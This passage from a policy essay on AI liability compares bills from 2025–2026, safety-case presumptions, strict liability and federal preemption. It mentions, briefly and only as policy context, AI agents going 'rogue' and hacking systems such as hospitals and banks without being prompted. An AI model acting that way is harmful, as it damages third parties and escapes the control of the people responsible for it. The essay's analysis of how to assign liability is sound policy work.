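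That decision also depends on how much the developer expects to lose in lawsuits without certification. If victims of misuse could win only one case in ten, the developer in the example would expect to pay $20 million and would not spend more than that on certification. The Institute for Law & AI told US senators that existing law will not sufficiently deter malicious and criminal misuse of AI. If so, a shield against misuse claims would add little to the protection developers already have. To attract developers to a safe harbour, legislators may need to strengthen liability outside it.

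### Presuming that an unprepared developer was at fault

A statute could shift the burden of proof. The victim of an AI accident would first have to show that the model caused the harm. If the developer had no adequate safety case when it released the model, the court would presume that the developer was careless unless it proved otherwise. If it had one, the victim would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. This approach resembles Wagner's plan for chemicals and the presumptions in the EU's new product liability rules.

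A statute could give a developer with a good safety case a stronger position in court without granting it immunity. The developer could still lose if it ignored a danger, so it would still have a reason to run further tests.

Suppose victims can prove causation half the time and, when they do, can prove fault one time in five. A developer that skips testing then has a 10% chance of paying for the $2 billion of harm if it occurs. Its expected liability is $20 million, less than the $25 million that testing costs, so it doesn't test. If the law presumes fault and the developer can't rebut it, expected liability rises to $100 million, and testing is clearly worthwhile. But if victims can prove causation only one time in ten, as might happen after a biological attack, expected liability is $20 million or less even with fault presumed. For harms this hard to trace, the statute would have to presume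 causation as well, and developers would object, with some justification, that they might pay for attacks in which their models played no part.

In American federal courts, a presumption normally requires the other side only to produce some evidence against it, and doesn't change who has to persuade the jury. A developer might therefore escape the presumption by having one engineer testify that the company had been careful, unless the statute stated that the developer must also persuade the jury.

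Somebody must also decide whether a safety case is adequate. If any document titled "safety case" is enough, companies will commission long, reassuring ones, as happened with the Nimrod. If a jury decides after a disaster, it may find any safety case inadequate because the harm still occurred, which would leave developers little reason to invest in a good one. Pierce raised the same problem about juries and testing. A regulator or licensed reviewer could instead judge the safety case at the time of release, and the court would consider only whether the developer had withheld something important or broken the stated conditions. The reliability of the presumption would then depend on the quality of the reviewer.

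### The two bills of autumn 2026

Neither of the liability bills that followed the summer's hacking incidents works this way, at least as reporters have described them. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, would amend the main federal law against hacking. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable measures against it. An agent's operators would be liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both developers and operators. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

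This is a fault rule, and the burden of proof stays with the victim or prosecutor. Because the rule covers what a developer "should have known," a developer couldn't avoid liability by never testing its model's hacking ability if a careful company would have tested it. A safety case would help the developer show that its measures were reasonable. For the criminal part of the bill, Congress couldn't simply presume fault, since the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime.

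On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is close to strict liability and differs from a presumption of fault, under which a developer can avoid liability by proving that it was careful.

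In the fitness class example, the person who lost a place could probably claim against the developer under Trahan's draft if the agent had caused a loss that the law recognises. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the claim would fail if the developer had put reasonable limits on the agent. The hospital attack is less clear, because both proposals deal with agents and the criminal might only have asked a chatbot for advice.

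An older proposal, the AI LEAD Act, comes closest in Congress to shifting the burden. Hawley introduced it with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, and it would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect without proof of any specific one. This would help a victim who can't see inside the model, but the court would draw the inference from the accident and give no special weight to a missing safety case. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill prescribes no particular steps and relies on liability to make developers design their products safely.

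| Proposal | When would the developer be liable? | What would evidence from before release do for it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | When its model causes a catastrophe | Little, except perhaps on punitive damages | Model text, July 2026 |
| California, SB 1047 | When the state proved a lack of reasonable care or another violation | Count as a factor in its favour | Vetoed, September 2024 |
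| RISE Act | For professional use, when it was reckless or failed to meet the conditions for immunity | Published documents would bring immunity | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | When the product was defective or lacked proper warnings | Help it defend the design | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | When it lacked reasonable measures and should have known the agent could hack | Help it prove reasonable measures | Introduced in autumn 2026 |
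| CLAIM Act | When its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Little | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

### The dispute over a federal shield

The Trump administration says it wants developers to be liable. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On 9 October, his AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

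Existing law is hard to rely on because lawyers don't agree on what it requires. The main hacking law requires proof of intent, which prosecutors would struggle to find when an agent acts unprompted. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear how a court would divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the business that used it. A developer that can't predict its liability has a weak reason to spend money on avoiding it.

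Other federal proposals would reduce developers' liability. The Fulcrum describes a policy framework under which developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress should avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. This would remove the hospital's best claim without requiring any evidence from the developer, whereas Ball's safe harbour at least requires the developer to earn the same protection.

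Senators argued about liability on 30 September, at a hearing that Hawley chaired on attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of his own party over new regulation. He said a company that makes its product recklessly should be responsible if the product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room. The Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst were more concerned about falling behind China, while the Democrat Andy Kim said the country couldn't rely on companies' voluntary commitments. The day before the hearing, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding".

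Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could already be used against developers, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asked for mandatory evaluators inside the companies and rules to preserve agents' written reasoning. Those records would help courts as well as safety reviewers. Sam Altman declined an invitation to appear. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with Hawley and Congress on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", a phrase that leaves its position on liability unclear.

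A federal law could also shield developers indirectly. Most tort claims arise under state law, which Congress can override. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, critics warned in a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website that the moratorium would also block lawsuits over deaths and injuries. They pointed out that the Supreme Court has treated liability claims as a form of regulation.

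The draft by Obernolte and Trahan raises the same question. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's later CLAIM Act suggests that a politician can want both fewer state rules and more liability. Ball takes a similar position in his draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, which combines a three-year national "learning period" with a stated aim to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way of holding AI companies accountable.

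If Congress overrides state AI laws, it could include a savings clause, which leaves certain state laws in force. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, has one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft overrides some state AI rules but allows states to give people greater protection. The draft would also impose a federal duty on developers to prevent foreseeable harm. Without a savings clause, developers may argue in every injury case that federal law bars the claim, and victims could spend years fighting that argument before a court looks at any safety evidence.
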